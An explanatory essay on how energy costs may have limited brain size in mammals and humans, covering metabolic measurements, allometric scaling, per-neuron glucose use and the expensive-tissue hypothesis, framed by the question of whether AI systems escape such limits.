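# Metabolic limits on brain size, and whether machines escape them

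## Brains, energy budgets and the question about machines

An adult human brain runs on about 20 watts. A single site that trains or runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems can draw hundreds of megawatts, and each hundred megawatts would power five million brains. Biologists have long argued that the energy needs of nervous tissue limited the size of animal brains, including the human brain. Some writers on AI argue that machines are free of that limit, because they don't have to forage for energy and their processors don't have to be small enough for birth. These writers conclude that an AI system could exceed human intelligence even if it used far more power than a brain does for the same work.

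The biological claim supports the claim about machines only if energy stopped brains from growing and larger brains would have been more intelligent. Perhaps energy did keep brains small, but larger ones would have been hardly any cleverer, in which case a machine gains little by escaping the limit. Machines might also outdo people for reasons unrelated to energy, such as better algorithms, and then the biology is mostly irrelevant.

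### Power, energy and what a body spends

Power is the rate at which something uses energy, and its unit, the watt, is one joule per second. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a brain that runs at 20 watts uses 480 watt-hours a day, or 0.48 kilowatt-hours (the unit on electricity bills). In joules, that is 20 watts × 86,400 seconds, or about 1.73 million. A kilocalorie (the "calorie" of food labels) is 4,184 joules, so the brain uses about 413 kilocalories a day. *The allometry of brain size in mammals* (Burger, George and colleagues, 2018) gives nearly the same figure, about 400 kilocalories, which is roughly 20 per cent of human energy use for an organ with 2 per cent of the body's mass.

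The brain's percentage share of the body's energy use depends on whether it is calculated from the basal metabolic rate or from total energy expenditure. Basal metabolic rate is the power a fasting body uses at complete rest, and "resting metabolic rate" is a slightly looser version of it. Total energy expenditure is everything the body uses in a day, including activity, growth and digestion. Take a body that uses 100 watts at rest and averages 125 watts over the whole day (round numbers, for illustration). Its 20-watt brain accounts for 20 per cent of the basal rate but only 16 per cent of the total. An animal that evolves a larger brain at an unchanged basal rate must use less energy in some other organ. If only its total expenditure is unchanged, it could have compensated by moving less or breeding more slowly.

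The brain's demand is also unusually steady. According to *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, animals cannot reduce the energy they allocate to the brain when they starve, and interruptions in supply generally do lasting harm to its development and performance. At 413 kilocalories a day, a person's brain uses about 2,900 kilocalories in a week, even if the person eats nothing. An animal therefore has to be able to feed its brain in the worst month of the year, not just in an average one.

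### Brain size against body size

Larger animals tend to have larger brains, so comparisons between species have to account for body size. Biologists usually do this with allometric scaling, a relation of the form Y = aM^b, where M is body mass, Y is the mass of an organ (or a rate, such as metabolic rate), and a and b are constants fitted to data. If b is 1, the organ makes up the same fraction of body mass in animals of all sizes, and if b is below 1, that fraction is smaller in larger animals. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope b.

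Burger and colleagues fitted the equation log₁₀(brain) = −1.26 + 0.75 × log₁₀(body) to data from 1,552 mammal species, with both masses in grams. By this equation, a typical 70-kilogram mammal has a brain of about 236 grams. Human brains weigh 1,300 to 1,400 grams, between five and six times as much, according to a table in *Brain Mass and Encephalization Quotients in the Domestic Industrial Pig (Sus scrofa)*. The same table gives a 46-kilogram chimpanzee a brain of 382 grams, a little over twice the 173 grams that the equation predicts.

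This ratio of actual to expected size is relative brain size. It is quite different from the raw ratio of brain to body mass, which is generally higher in small mammals. For example, the same equation gives a 25-gram mouse a brain of about 0.6 grams, one-fortieth of its mass and a larger fraction than in humans.

The "expected" brain depends heavily on who fitted the line and to which animals. An older and widely used version is the encephalization quotient of Harry Jerison, who took the expected brain to be 0.12 × (body mass)^0.67, as *The impact of locomotion on the brain evolution of squirrels* sets out. Burger and colleagues also fitted primates alone, and refitted all mammals with phylogenetic control, a statistical correction for the fact that related species are not independent data points (their set includes 351 rodents, which are hardly 351 separate experiments). The predictions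 for a 70-kilogram body, worked out from each set of constants, are far apart:

| Line | Slope b | Expected brain | Human brain (1,350 g) as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerison's equation | 0.67 | 212 g | 6.4 |
| All mammals, Burger and colleagues | 0.75 | 236 g | 5.7 |
| Primates only, Burger and colleagues | 0.79 | 487 g | 2.8 |
| All mammals with phylogenetic control, Burger and colleagues | 0.57 | 85 g | 16 |

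Humans are well above every line, but "six times the expected size" means little unless the line is specified. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* argues that no mammal has an expected brain size, because each group of species has its own slope. Burger and colleagues found slopes ranging from 0.24 in bandicoots to 0.81 in bats.

More recent work suggests that much of this variety comes from fitting straight lines to a curved relationship. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, analysed 1,504 mammals and found that even on logarithmic axes brain size rises less steeply as bodies get bigger. One curve for all mammals fitted better than a separate line for each order. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, extended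 the result to 4,679 animal species, including insects and fish. In their example, the sperm whale's brain weighs about 7.8 kilograms, far less than the 12 or so that a straight line predicts but slightly more than the curve's prediction of about 7. Humans still stand out after this correction, since Venditti and colleagues found that relative brain mass on the branch leading to humans evolved about 23 times as fast as the mammalian background.

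Brain mass and basal metabolic rate both rise with roughly the 0.75 power of body mass. If every gram of brain used the same power, brains would take a constant share of the resting energy budget in small and large mammals alike. The anthropologist Robert Martin argued along these lines that energy limits brain size. Karbowski (2007), in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, objected that a gram of brain uses less power in species with larger brains, because the brain's energy use rises with only the 0.86 power of its own mass. Multiplying 0.75 by 0.86 gives about 0.65, so the brain's energy use rises more slowly with body mass than the whole body's does. On those exponents, a mammal a thousand times heavier than another would spend about half as large a share of its resting energy on its brain, which is not what one would expect if brains grew until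 they used a fixed share of the supply.

Venditti and colleagues tested for an energy effect more directly by adding basal metabolic rate to their model for 572 species. It improved predictions of brain size beyond body mass alone, which is consistent with the idea that energy matters. But the curve remained, so they doubt that large mammals have relatively small brains because they cannot feed larger ones. Burger and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody knows why the slope is three-quarters. The scaling data are compatible with an energy limit but do not establish one.

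### Three things "constraint" can mean

Biologists mean different things when they write that energy "constrains" the brain, and these meanings lead to different predictions about what would happen if energy became plentiful.

One possibility is that a physical limit fixed the size of the human brain, and a larger one would have failed however much people ate. Blood has to carry away the heat that brain tissue gives off, signals take time to cross the brain, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis.

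The limit on brain size is much softer if natural selection favors the size with the best balance between energy use and cognitive benefits. *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search*, which reports an experiment on guppies, proposes that vertebrate species have different optimal brain sizes because this balance differs from one way of life to another. On this view, an animal could have a larger brain but would leave fewer surviving offspring than it does with its present one, and either richer food or greater benefits from cleverness would raise the optimal size.

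The strictest economic version assumes a fixed energy budget. Suppose the body's supply is fixed at 100 watts. If the brain grows from 20 watts to 30, the other organs have 70 watts instead of 80, and something has to shrink or slow down. The expensive-tissue hypothesis makes this kind of claim, holding that a smaller gut freed the energy for a larger human brain. *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, a study of cichlid fish, lists three quantities that might vary with brain size if energy is the constraint: investment in other energy-intensive tissues, overall metabolic rate, and investment in reproduction. If the metabolic rate can rise, the budget isn't fixed, and the question is again whether the extra food was worth the effort of finding it.

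Many researchers now work with a broader idea, the expensive brain hypothesis. As *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* describes it, a species can support a larger brain if it secures a higher and steadier intake of energy, or if it spends less on functions such as digestion, growth or reproduction. This breadth makes the hypothesis harder to refute. A failure to find small guts in large-brained animals refutes the expensive-tissue hypothesis in its simple form, but not the broader hypothesis, because the animals may have saved energy elsewhere.

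### Cost-limited and benefit-limited brains

If brain size depends on a trade-off between the energy brain tissue uses and the benefits it brings, we can still ask what would happen if the tissue needed less energy. A brain is energy-limited if more tissue would help its owner but use too much energy, and benefit-limited if more tissue would add little even if it used little energy.

In a toy model, let x be brain size and c the number of offspring lost by feeding one more gram of brain. Let the benefit of that gram be k/x^s, where k is a constant and s measures how fast returns diminish. Selection stops enlarging the brain when the benefit of the next gram equals c, at x = (k/c)^(1/s). Halving c therefore multiplies brain size by 2^(1/s). If returns diminish slowly (s = 0.5), the brain becomes four times as large, but if they diminish sharply (s = 4), it grows by only 19 per cent. The first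 brain was largely cost-limited and the second largely benefit-limited, though the distinction is one of degree.

Before the energy requirement fell, the two animals could have had brains that were the same size and used the same amount of power. Even a precise measurement of a brain's power consumption therefore cannot settle which kind it is. Settling that requires evidence about the benefits, or a case in which the energy requirement changed and brain size could change in response.

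The argument about machines depends on whether the human brain is cost-limited or benefit-limited. If it is cost-limited, evolution stopped at a point where more tissue would still have been useful, and a builder who can pay for megawatts may be able to go further. If it is benefit-limited, cheap energy removes a constraint that had little effect. But even a benefit-limited brain may not rule out more intelligent machines, because "benefit" in the biological model means surviving offspring. The ability to prove harder theorems might have done nothing for a forager's children, so the human brain could be benefit-limited in evolutionary terms even if a larger one would have been more intelligent.

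In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of advanced AI, presents a version of the optimistic case. He points out that nobody can hire a researcher with three times the usual cranial volume, so getting more thinking done means hiring more people. An owner of computing power could instead use it to build larger, faster or better-designed minds, and he expects each of these to work better than simply adding more minds. He also claims that the evolution of hominids, the human lineage, shows no sign of diminishing returns, though he concedes that this is hard to quantify.

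Biologists also disagree about the benefits of larger brains. Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025), in *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, start from the premise that larger brains generally improve sensory, motor and cognitive functioning. If so, benefits alone cannot explain why only some classes of vertebrates evolved larger brains, and the explanation should lie in costs or constraints. *Brain size varies with temperature in vertebrates*, however, calls the evidence for any direct link between brain size and intelligence inconclusive. The argument that costs limit brain size is weaker for readers who doubt the premise of Song and colleagues, because they have less reason to think that small-brained animals would have benefited from larger brains.

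Yudkowsky's own reading of the fossils adds a difficulty for any case for machines that rests on energy alone. He thinks that most of the difference between *Homo sapiens* and *Australopithecus*, an early hominid with a much smaller brain, probably came from better algorithms, and that if a fourfold larger *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, humans would have evolved much sooner. In the toy model, better wiring raised k, the value of each additional gram, and so made a larger brain worth the food it needed. Hominid brains could have grown for that reason even if energy had never become easier to obtain, and a machine with megawatts of power but poor algorithms would lack what made the extra tissue worthwhile.

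## Measurements of what a brain costs

The brain stores very little fuel or oxygen, so the blood has to deliver almost everything it uses as it uses it. Physiologists can therefore work out how much power the brain uses by comparing the blood that enters with the blood that leaves. The figure of 20 watts comes from such measurements, and the most widely quoted ones are more than sixty years old.

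### From blood samples to watts

Seymour Kety and Carl Schmidt devised the classic method in the 1940s. It rests on a simple balance:

oxygen used per minute = blood flow × (oxygen in arterial blood − oxygen in venous blood)

The difference in oxygen comes from two blood samples, one from an artery and one from the jugular vein near where it leaves the skull. To find the flow, the experimenter has the subject breathe a gas that the body does not consume, originally nitrous oxide. The gas dissolves in the brain until tissue and blood reach equilibrium. Until then, arterial blood carries more of it than venous blood, and faster flow closes the gap sooner. Flow per gram of brain equals the amount of gas a gram holds at equilibrium, divided by the area between the curves of arterial and venous concentration over time. *Argon does not affect cerebral circulation or metabolism in male humans* describes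 a more recent version, in which 30 patients awaiting cardiovascular surgery breathed 70 per cent argon and 30 per cent oxygen.

A review that Louis Sokoloff published in 1960 supplies typical figures for a young adult, which the online database BioNumbers reproduces. Each 100 grams of brain receives about 55 millilitres of blood a minute (BioNumbers' *Blood flow required by central nervous system* quotes the passage) and uses 3.5 millilitres of oxygen, the value in BioNumbers' *Average rate of oxygen consumption of the brain*. For a 1,400-gram brain the calculation goes like this:

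- Blood flow is 55 × 14 = 770 millilitres a minute.
- Each 100 millilitres of blood loses about 6.4 millilitres of oxygen (3.5 ÷ 55).
- Oxygen use is therefore 770 × 0.064, or about 49 millilitres a minute.
- Burning glucose releases about 21 joules per millilitre of oxygen, so 49 millilitres releases 1,029 joules a minute, or 17 watts.

Calculating the brain's power from its glucose use instead of its oxygen use raises the estimate to about 20 watts. BioNumbers' *Relationship between oxygen and glucose metabolism in normal young adult human brain* gives Sokoloff's values as 31 micromoles of glucose and 156 of oxygen per 100 grams of brain per minute. The 20-watt estimate assumes that the brain burns all this glucose completely. But that would take six molecules of oxygen per molecule of glucose, and 156 micromoles of oxygen is enough for only 26 of the 31. The brain doesn't fully burn the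 rest, so it gets much less energy from it. The real power is probably nearer 17 watts, so "20 watts" is slightly high, but the difference is too small to matter in a comparison with megawatts.

Measurements also vary between people. In *Brain glucose extraction is fixed at 10% despite twofold variability*, Duffy, Caldwell and colleagues (2025) measured blood flow by ultrasound in 75 healthy adults aged 21 to 41 and sampled the blood entering and leaving the brain. Flow was below 500 millilitres a minute in the lowest tenth of participants and above 1,000 in the highest tenth. Those with low flow partly made up for it by extracting a larger fraction of the oxygen. The average fraction was 33 per cent, which fits the calculation above, since arterial blood carries roughly 20 millilitres of oxygen per 100 millilitres of blood. Glucose extraction stayed near 10 per cent whatever the flow, so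 glucose uptake depended more on delivery than oxygen use did. Glucose uptake is therefore a less reliable guide than oxygen use to how much power a brain is using.

The main imaging method, positron emission tomography (PET), tracks glucose. The subject is injected with a radioactive compound similar to glucose, which cells take up but cannot fully break down. The compound accumulates where glucose use is high, and detectors around the head pick up its radiation. Researchers convert the signal into a rate of glucose use per gram of tissue, then multiply by brain volume to get a total for the whole brain. PET can also track oxygen with a different tracer, and *Brain strain* (2026), a review of these methods, describes PET as the usual gold standard for regional measurements. Because it exposes subjects to radiation, PET is hard to justify in healthy children.

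### The brain's share in adults and in other species

Sokoloff calculated that 49 millilitres of oxygen a minute is almost 20 per cent of a young adult's basal consumption, which implies that the whole body uses about 88 watts. The glucose figure for the brain would make the share about 23 per cent. The usual range of 20 to 25 per cent is therefore about as precise as the methods allow. The range also rests on fewer independent measurements than one might expect from how often it is quoted. BioNumbers' *Percent of resting metabolism that is attributed to brain* traces the 20 per cent in a much-cited 2001 paper to Kety in 1957, Sokoloff in 1960 and one review from the 1990s.

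Other animals devote much less of their resting energy to the brain. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* (Judaš, Sedmak and Kostović, 2013) puts the share at about 8 per cent for anthropoid primates (monkeys and apes) and 3 to 4 per cent for most mammals. *Astrocytes Drive Divergent Metabolic Gene Expression in Humans and Chimpanzees* (Zintel, Pizzollo and colleagues, 2023) puts it at less than 10 per cent for chimpanzees.

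Some of these animal figures are estimates from brain weight. Mink, Blumenschine and Adams (1981), in *Ratio of central nervous system to body metabolism in vertebrates*, used an equation in which oxygen use per gram falls with the 0.13 power of brain weight. For a 1,400-gram human brain, their equation for warm-blooded animals gives about 2.9 millilitres per 100 grams a minute, nearly a fifth below Sokoloff's 3.5. An error of that size could change a figure of 8 per cent to 10, but it could not close the gap between other primates and humans.

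### The brain's share in childhood

A child's brain uses a much larger share of the body's resting energy than an adult's. Judaš and colleagues cite older estimates by Holliday of 87 per cent in a newborn and 44 per cent at age five. By those estimates the share is highest at birth, when the brain is largest relative to the body. That was the common belief until 2014, according to Northwestern University's *A long childhood feeds the hungry human brain* (2014).

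Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, combined existing PET and MRI data to calculate the brain's glucose use from birth to adulthood. They then converted the body's energy use into equivalent grams of glucose and compared the two:

| Age | Share of resting metabolism (boys / girls) | Share of total daily requirement (boys / girls) |
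|---|---|---|
| Birth | 52.5% / 59.8% | 35.4% / 38.7% |
| Childhood peak | 66.3% / 65.0% | 43.3% / 43.8% |

The right-hand figures are lower because they are shares of the total energy requirement, which for boys at the peak is about 1.5 times the resting requirement. At the peak, the brain uses a little over two-fifths of the energy in the child's food. Popular accounts often give this share as two-thirds, which is the brain's share of the resting requirement.

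The peak comes after birth, not at birth as brain size alone would predict, because a newborn's brain uses less glucose per gram than an adult's. According to the review *Glucose metabolism impairment as a hallmark of progressive myoclonus epilepsies*, glucose use per gram reaches the adult level at about two years and twice that level at three or four, then starts to fall after nine. Children of this age have a surplus of synapses (the connections between neurons), which take energy to run, and the brain later prunes many of them.

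Kuzawa and colleagues also found that body growth slows as the brain's demand for energy rises, is slowest at about the age when demand peaks, and speeds up again as demand falls. They interpret this as evidence that humans evolved to grow slowly in childhood to leave enough fuel for the brain. The pattern fits that explanation, but brain demand and body growth both change with age, so they could move in opposite directions without one causing the other.

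*Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?* (Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial check. The team, which included Kuzawa, used MRI to measure blood flow to the brain in 82 people, 42 of them aged 12 or under. Flow peaked at 5.6 years, close to the 5.2 years from PET, and average body mass index was lowest at 4.9 years. But children with unusually high flow for their age were no thinner than their peers, whereas they might be expected to be thinner if the brain were taking fuel from the body. With 42 children and a single measurement of each, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

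Another difficulty is that slowing growth saves little energy directly. A five-year-old gains roughly 2 kilograms a year, or between 5 and 6 grams a day. Even at 5 kilocalories per gram of new tissue, this growth takes less than 30 kilocalories a day. Kuzawa and colleagues put the brain's peak glucose use in boys at 167 grams a day, or about 620 kilocalories. Stopping growth completely would cover only a small part of that, so if slow growth frees enough energy for the brain, it must do so mainly by keeping the rest of the body small, which reduces the energy needed to maintain it.

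Researchers also dispute how much energy a child's brain uses. If the brain burned all 167 grams of glucose, it would run at about 30 watts, well above an adult's. But oxygen use per gram at age six is only about 25 per cent above the level in young adults, according to the same review on glucose metabolism. The brain is close to adult size by then, so the oxygen figure suggests about 21 watts. Aronoff and colleagues mention an argument that the childhood peak may be as much as 30 per cent smaller when measured by oxygen use than by glucose use. Applying that correction to the 66 per cent gives 46 per cent, close to Holliday's old figure for a five-year-old.

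One explanation is that children's brains turn some of the extra glucose into new tissue, in which case the glucose must still come from food but produces little power. But *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations* (2018) finds no support for a rise in unburned glucose during childhood. If that is right, the glucose and oxygen measurements are inconsistent. Better data are hard to get because, as *Impact of glucose metabolism on the developing brain* points out, most children who have had such scans were patients, often with epilepsy or suspected brain injury. A peak in mid-childhood looks reasonably secure because several methods show it, but its height is much less certain.

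### Signalling, upkeep and hard thinking

Neurons signal by letting ions (charged atoms) flow through their membranes. They then have to pump the ions back, using ATP, the molecule that carries energy within cells. About 70 per cent of the energy from the brain's glucose goes to signalling, according to *Impact of glucose metabolism on the developing brain*. The rest goes to upkeep, such as maintaining the resting voltage across the membrane and moving materials along the cell.

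A brain would save little energy by thinking less, because it signals all the time and a task adds little. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) collects measurements showing that visual stimulation raises ATP production in the visual cortex by 8 to 12 per cent, and that touch raises metabolism in the corresponding area by 5 per cent. If a hard problem raised energy use by 10 per cent in a fifth of the brain, the whole brain's use would go up by 2 per cent, or 0.4 watts. General anaesthesia cuts consumption by about 45 per cent, but an unconscious animal cannot feed itself or run away.

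An animal with a larger brain must therefore supply the extra tissue with energy all day, whether or not it is thinking hard. Herculano-Houzel goes further, taking the small response to stimulation as evidence that neurons already work near the limit of their energy supply. That is possible, but the response would also be small if background activity accounted for most of the energy use and the supply had plenty to spare.

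### A fixed cost per neuron?

Brain mass is a poor guide to energy use because neuron density varies. Herculano-Houzel therefore calculated energy use per neuron. She took published rates of glucose use in awake, resting animals from Karbowski's compilation, multiplied them by brain mass, and divided by her laboratory's neuron counts. To count neurons, her group breaks preserved brain tissue down into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, counts the nuclei in a sample under a microscope, and uses an antibody to identify those from neurons.

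Both kinds of data existed for only six species. In the table, a femtomole is a billionth of a micromole:

| Species | Brain mass (g) | Neurons | Glucose per gram (micromoles a minute) | Glucose per neuron (femtomoles a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.42 | 71 million | 0.89 | 5.20 |
| Rat | 1.8 | 200 million | 0.68 | 6.10 |
| Squirrel | 5.5 | 472 million | 0.60 | 7.05 |
| Macaque | 87 | 6.4 billion | 0.36 | 4.93 |
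| Baboon | 149 | 10.9 billion | 0.44 | 6.00 |
| Human | 1,509 | 86 billion | 0.31 | 5.44 |

The number of neurons varies more than 1,200-fold across these animals, while glucose use per neuron varies only 1.4-fold. The fitted exponent is 0.988, so a brain with twice as many neurons uses 1.98 times as much glucose. The average neuron uses 5.79 femtomoles of glucose a minute, which is about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, or 0.29 watts. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would use 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts. This is higher than the 17 to 20 watts calculated earlier, mainly because it assumes all the glucose is burned and is based on a heavier brain and a six-species average that is higher than the human value.

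If this is right, it would explain the human brain's 20 per cent share without any special human metabolism. Primates pack neurons more tightly than rodents do, and the human brain has about ten times as many as a rodent brain of the same size would have. It would also weaken an argument against the energy limit, based on Karbowski's work, that larger brains use less power per gram. Herculano-Houzel attributes that decline to the larger brains in the sample having less densely packed neurons. Among primates, density changes little with brain size, so a larger primate brain uses hardly less power per gram than a smaller one.

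The rule is based on only six species, three rodents and three primates, and is untested in carnivores, elephants and whales. The straight line through the data has an r² of 1.0, but this is weak support because the human brain has eight times as many neurons as the next largest, and almost any fitted line will pass close to a point that far from the others. The narrow range of the per-neuron values is better evidence. Herculano-Houzel also reports no significant correlation between energy use per neuron and brain size, though six points could reveal only a very strong trend. Oxygen data exist for just four of the species, and oxygen use per neuron varies 1.8-fold among them.

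The whole-brain average also combines regions that use very different amounts of energy. A neuron in the cerebral cortex uses about 17 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that contains about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons. Glucose use per neuron varies more between species within each region than for the whole brain. The standard deviation is about 33 per cent of the mean in the cortex and 41 per cent in the cerebellum, against 13 per cent overall. The figure of 6 kilocalories therefore applies only to animals with the usual ratio of cortical to cerebellar neurons. Adding a billion neurons to the human cortex alone would take about 16 kilocalories a day.

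The energy a brain uses per operation can vary even if the energy it uses per neuron is fixed. *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* found that glucose use per synapse may be five or six times lower in the cortex of humans and rhesus monkeys than in the cortex of rats and cats, which have smaller brains. Larger brains may therefore do more with the same energy per neuron by having more connections and using each one less.

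The rule is therefore adequate for estimating how much energy primate brains use. Herculano-Houzel estimates that an orangutan has about 30 billion neurons, so an ancestor with a brain of that size would have needed another 180 kilocalories a day to support twice as many. Models of feeding time use this energy requirement per neuron to estimate whether the ancestor could have found enough food.

### Energy savings in human neurons

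If energy was scarce, one would expect the cells that use the most to have ways of saving it. Szegedi, Douida and colleagues look for such savings in fast-spiking interneurons in their January 2026 review, *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex*. These cells inhibit their neighbours and keep the timing of cortical activity precise. They fire at high rates, so they are among the cortical neurons that use the most energy.

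According to the review, human fast-spiking cells have a higher input resistance than those of rats and mice, meaning that fewer ions leak through the membrane. By Ohm's law, a cell with twice the resistance needs half the current for the same change in voltage, so it has fewer ions to pump back afterwards. The human cells also fire at a lower threshold, because they lack one type of potassium channel that opposes firing in rodents.

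Higher resistance makes the membrane's voltage change more slowly, which is a drawback in cells that have to be fast. Other differences appear to compensate. Between 60 and 80 per cent of the human cells have some myelin (fatty insulation) on their axons, against 25 to 40 per cent in mice, and the insulation is thicker. Human dendrites, the branches that receive signals, have fewer forks, so signals weaken less on their way to the cell body. The synapses that excite the human cells are fewer but stronger, with about 6.2 release sites per active zone compared with 1.6 in rats.

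These measurements cover structure and electrical behaviour, not how much ATP a human fast-spiking cell uses, so Szegedi and colleagues infer the saving from the physics. They acknowledge that nobody has compared the number or density of mitochondria, which produce most of a cell's ATP, in human and rodent fast-spiking cells. Because the comparison is with rodents, the differences may also have arisen in early primates, long before human brains became large.

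Zintel and colleagues grew neurons and astrocytes (support cells that supply neurons with fuel) from human and chimpanzee stem cells, using three cell lines per species. About 12 per cent of genes differed in activity between the species in astrocytes, compared with 6 per cent in neurons, and the pattern in human astrocytes suggested a greater capacity to produce energy. This is compatible with individual human neurons using less energy, because a brain with so many neurons can still need a larger total supply.

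Whatever the size of these savings, the average human neuron does not use noticeably less energy than neurons in other species. It uses 5.44 femtomoles of glucose a minute, only 6 per cent below the six-species mean, and the average macaque neuron uses less. The savings may have kept larger neurons from using more energy than smaller ones did, as Szegedi and colleagues' account would suggest. Even so, selection would favor a cell that did the same work with less energy whether or not energy had limited brain size.

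## Comparisons across species: did the gut pay for the brain?

A human neuron uses about as much energy as a macaque's, so when the brains of human ancestors tripled in size, they needed roughly three times as much energy. The extra energy could have come from more food or from savings elsewhere in the body. Aiello and Wheeler (1995) argued in *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis* that it was saved by a smaller gut. If they were right, human ancestors had little energy to spare, and their brains could grow only as another organ shrank.

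### The energy a smaller gut saves

The anthropologist Leslie Aiello and her colleague Peter Wheeler started from a puzzle about basal metabolic rate. Aiello's *Brains and guts in human evolution* (1997), which restates the hypothesis, gives 14.6 watts for the brain of a 65-kilogram man and 3.0 watts for the brain of an average mammal of his weight. The difference is 13 per cent of his basal rate of 90.6 watts, so people ought to have unusually high basal rates. But according to Aiello, the human rate is about average for a mammal of that size.

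The usual explanation for how people fuel their large brains had been that they eat richer food. Aiello objected that richer food supplies extra energy only if people eat as much as other primates do, and hunter-gatherers eat considerably less each day than smaller-brained primates. She also cited a 1989 survey that found no tendency for large-brained mammals to have high metabolic rates.

Aiello and Wheeler therefore looked for an organ that uses less energy in humans than in other primates. The brain, heart, kidneys, liver and gut make up just under 7 per cent of the human body's mass but account for just under 70 per cent of its basal metabolic rate. For each of these organs they compared the mass in a typical 65-kilogram human with the mass expected in a primate of that weight. The expected masses for the brain and gut come from allometric lines fitted to 26 and 22 primate species:

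- log₁₀(brain in grams) = 0.72 × log₁₀(body in kilograms) + 1.35
- log₁₀(gut in kilograms) = 0.853 × log₁₀(body in kilograms) − 1.271

At 65 kilograms, these equations predict a brain of 0.45 kilograms and a gut of 1.88. Multiplying the gap between actual and expected mass by an organ's power per kilogram gives the watts added or saved:

| Organ | Expected mass (kg) | Human mass (kg) | Watts per kg | Difference (watts) |
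|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 0.45 | 1.30 | 11.2 | +9.5 |
| Gut | 1.88 | 1.10 | 12.2 | −9.5 |
| Liver | 1.6 | 1.4 | 12.2 | about −2 |
| Heart | 0.32 | 0.30 | 32.3 | −0.6 |
| Kidneys | 0.24 | 0.30 | 23.3 | +1.4 |

The human brain is 0.85 kilograms heavier than expected, and the additional tissue uses 9.5 watts, or about 196 kilocalories a day. The gut is 0.78 kilograms lighter than expected and saves the same amount. (The brain's extra demand is 9.5 watts here, not 11.6, because the comparison is with a primate, and primates have larger brains than most mammals.)

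The match is closer than the data can justify. If the expected gut were 10 per cent lighter, which is a small error for a line fitted to 22 species, the saving would fall by 2.3 watts, a quarter of the brain's extra demand. Aiello and Wheeler also give the gut and the liver the same 12.2 watts per kilogram, which looks like one estimate for both organs together. If the gut's rate were half that, the smaller gut would save less than 5 watts. The calculation is strong evidence that a small gut saves a useful amount of energy, but much weaker evidence that the saving exactly balances the brain's demand.

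### Why the gut, and how diet matters

Aiello ruled out shrinking the other organs as a way to save the energy a larger brain needs. The heart must be large enough to pump blood around the whole body, and the kidneys large enough to concentrate urine, so neither can shrink much in a body of a given size. The liver stores glucose and releases it steadily to the brain, so an animal with a larger brain can hardly manage with a smaller liver. Muscle uses only about 0.5 watts per kilogram at rest, so saving 9.5 watts would mean replacing 19 kilograms of it, or 70 per cent of a man's muscle, with tissue that used no energy.

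Humans may still save a smaller amount of energy by having less muscle. *Effects of brain evolution on human nutrition and metabolism* (2007), a review, describes humans as having relatively little muscle as well as small guts. A man with 5 kilograms less muscle than an ape of his weight would save 2.5 watts at rest, and more when he moved.

The gut can vary because its size depends on diet as well as body size. Leaves are bulky and hard to digest, so a leaf-eater needs a large gut with chambers to ferment them. Ripe fruit, oily seeds and meat need much less processing. The siamang, a large gibbon that eats a lot of leaves, has a larger gut and a smaller brain for its size than the lar gibbon, which eats more fruit. Across 18 primate species, Aiello and Wheeler found a correlation of −0.69 between relative gut size and relative brain size.

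In their account, better food led to a smaller gut, which freed energy for the brain. Aiello calls diet a "prime releaser" of brain growth rather than a "prime mover". Better food made the energy for a larger brain available, but something else had to make a larger brain useful, such as living in larger groups or having to remember where food was over a wide territory. In the toy model of brain size, better food lowered the cost c, while larger groups or a wider territory raised the benefit k.

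Aiello finds support in fossils of *Homo ergaster*, an early form of *Homo erectus* that appeared soon after 2 million years ago. Its braincase held just over 800 cubic centimetres, about 70 per cent more than the australopithecine average of 469. A skeleton from Nariokotome in Kenya also has a narrower waist and pelvis than australopithecines had, which leaves less room for intestines. But guts don't fossilise, and a narrow trunk could also have helped with running or keeping cool.

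After this increase, brain size changed little until about 500,000 years ago. Aiello infers that whatever had made larger brains useful was specific to the earlier period. If so, brains stopped growing because more tissue brought too little benefit, even though the better diet remained. Alternatively, energy may have been the limit, because brain growth had used up everything the smaller gut saved. The fossils are compatible with either explanation.

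### A test on 100 mammals

If the trade-off between brain and gut reflects a general limit on energy, it should be visible in other animals. In *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011) tested whether mammals with large brains for their size tend to have smaller guts or other energy-intensive organs. They compared 100 species, including 23 primates, using data from 191 wild and captive animals, according to Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate*.

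Navarrete and colleagues measured organ sizes relative to fat-free body mass, which made for a fairer test of the hypothesis. If one animal carries 2 kilograms more fat than another but has the same brain and gut, both organs look small relative to its total body mass. Differences in fatness can therefore make brain size and gut size appear to rise and fall together, which could hide a real trade-off. The researchers also controlled for how closely the species were related.

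With these controls, they found no negative correlation between brain size and the size of the gut or any other expensive organ, but large-brained mammals tended to have less body fat. Both fat and a large brain can protect an animal from starvation, fat by storing energy and a large brain by helping the animal find food in a bad season. Humans are an exception, with both large brains and a lot of fat.

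In an email to Live Science, Aiello praised the data set but said the test covered mammals in general, while her hypothesis concerned human origins. She and Wheeler also defended the hypothesis in National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains*, but Robert Martin, an earlier proponent of an energy limit, took the opposite view there.

Aiello's objection has some merit, because a trade-off could have occurred in one lineage without showing up in an analysis of 100 species, most of which met their energy needs some other way. But her case relied on a correlation across 18 primates. If comparisons between species are irrelevant to humans, so is that correlation, and her only remaining evidence is the organ table for a single species.

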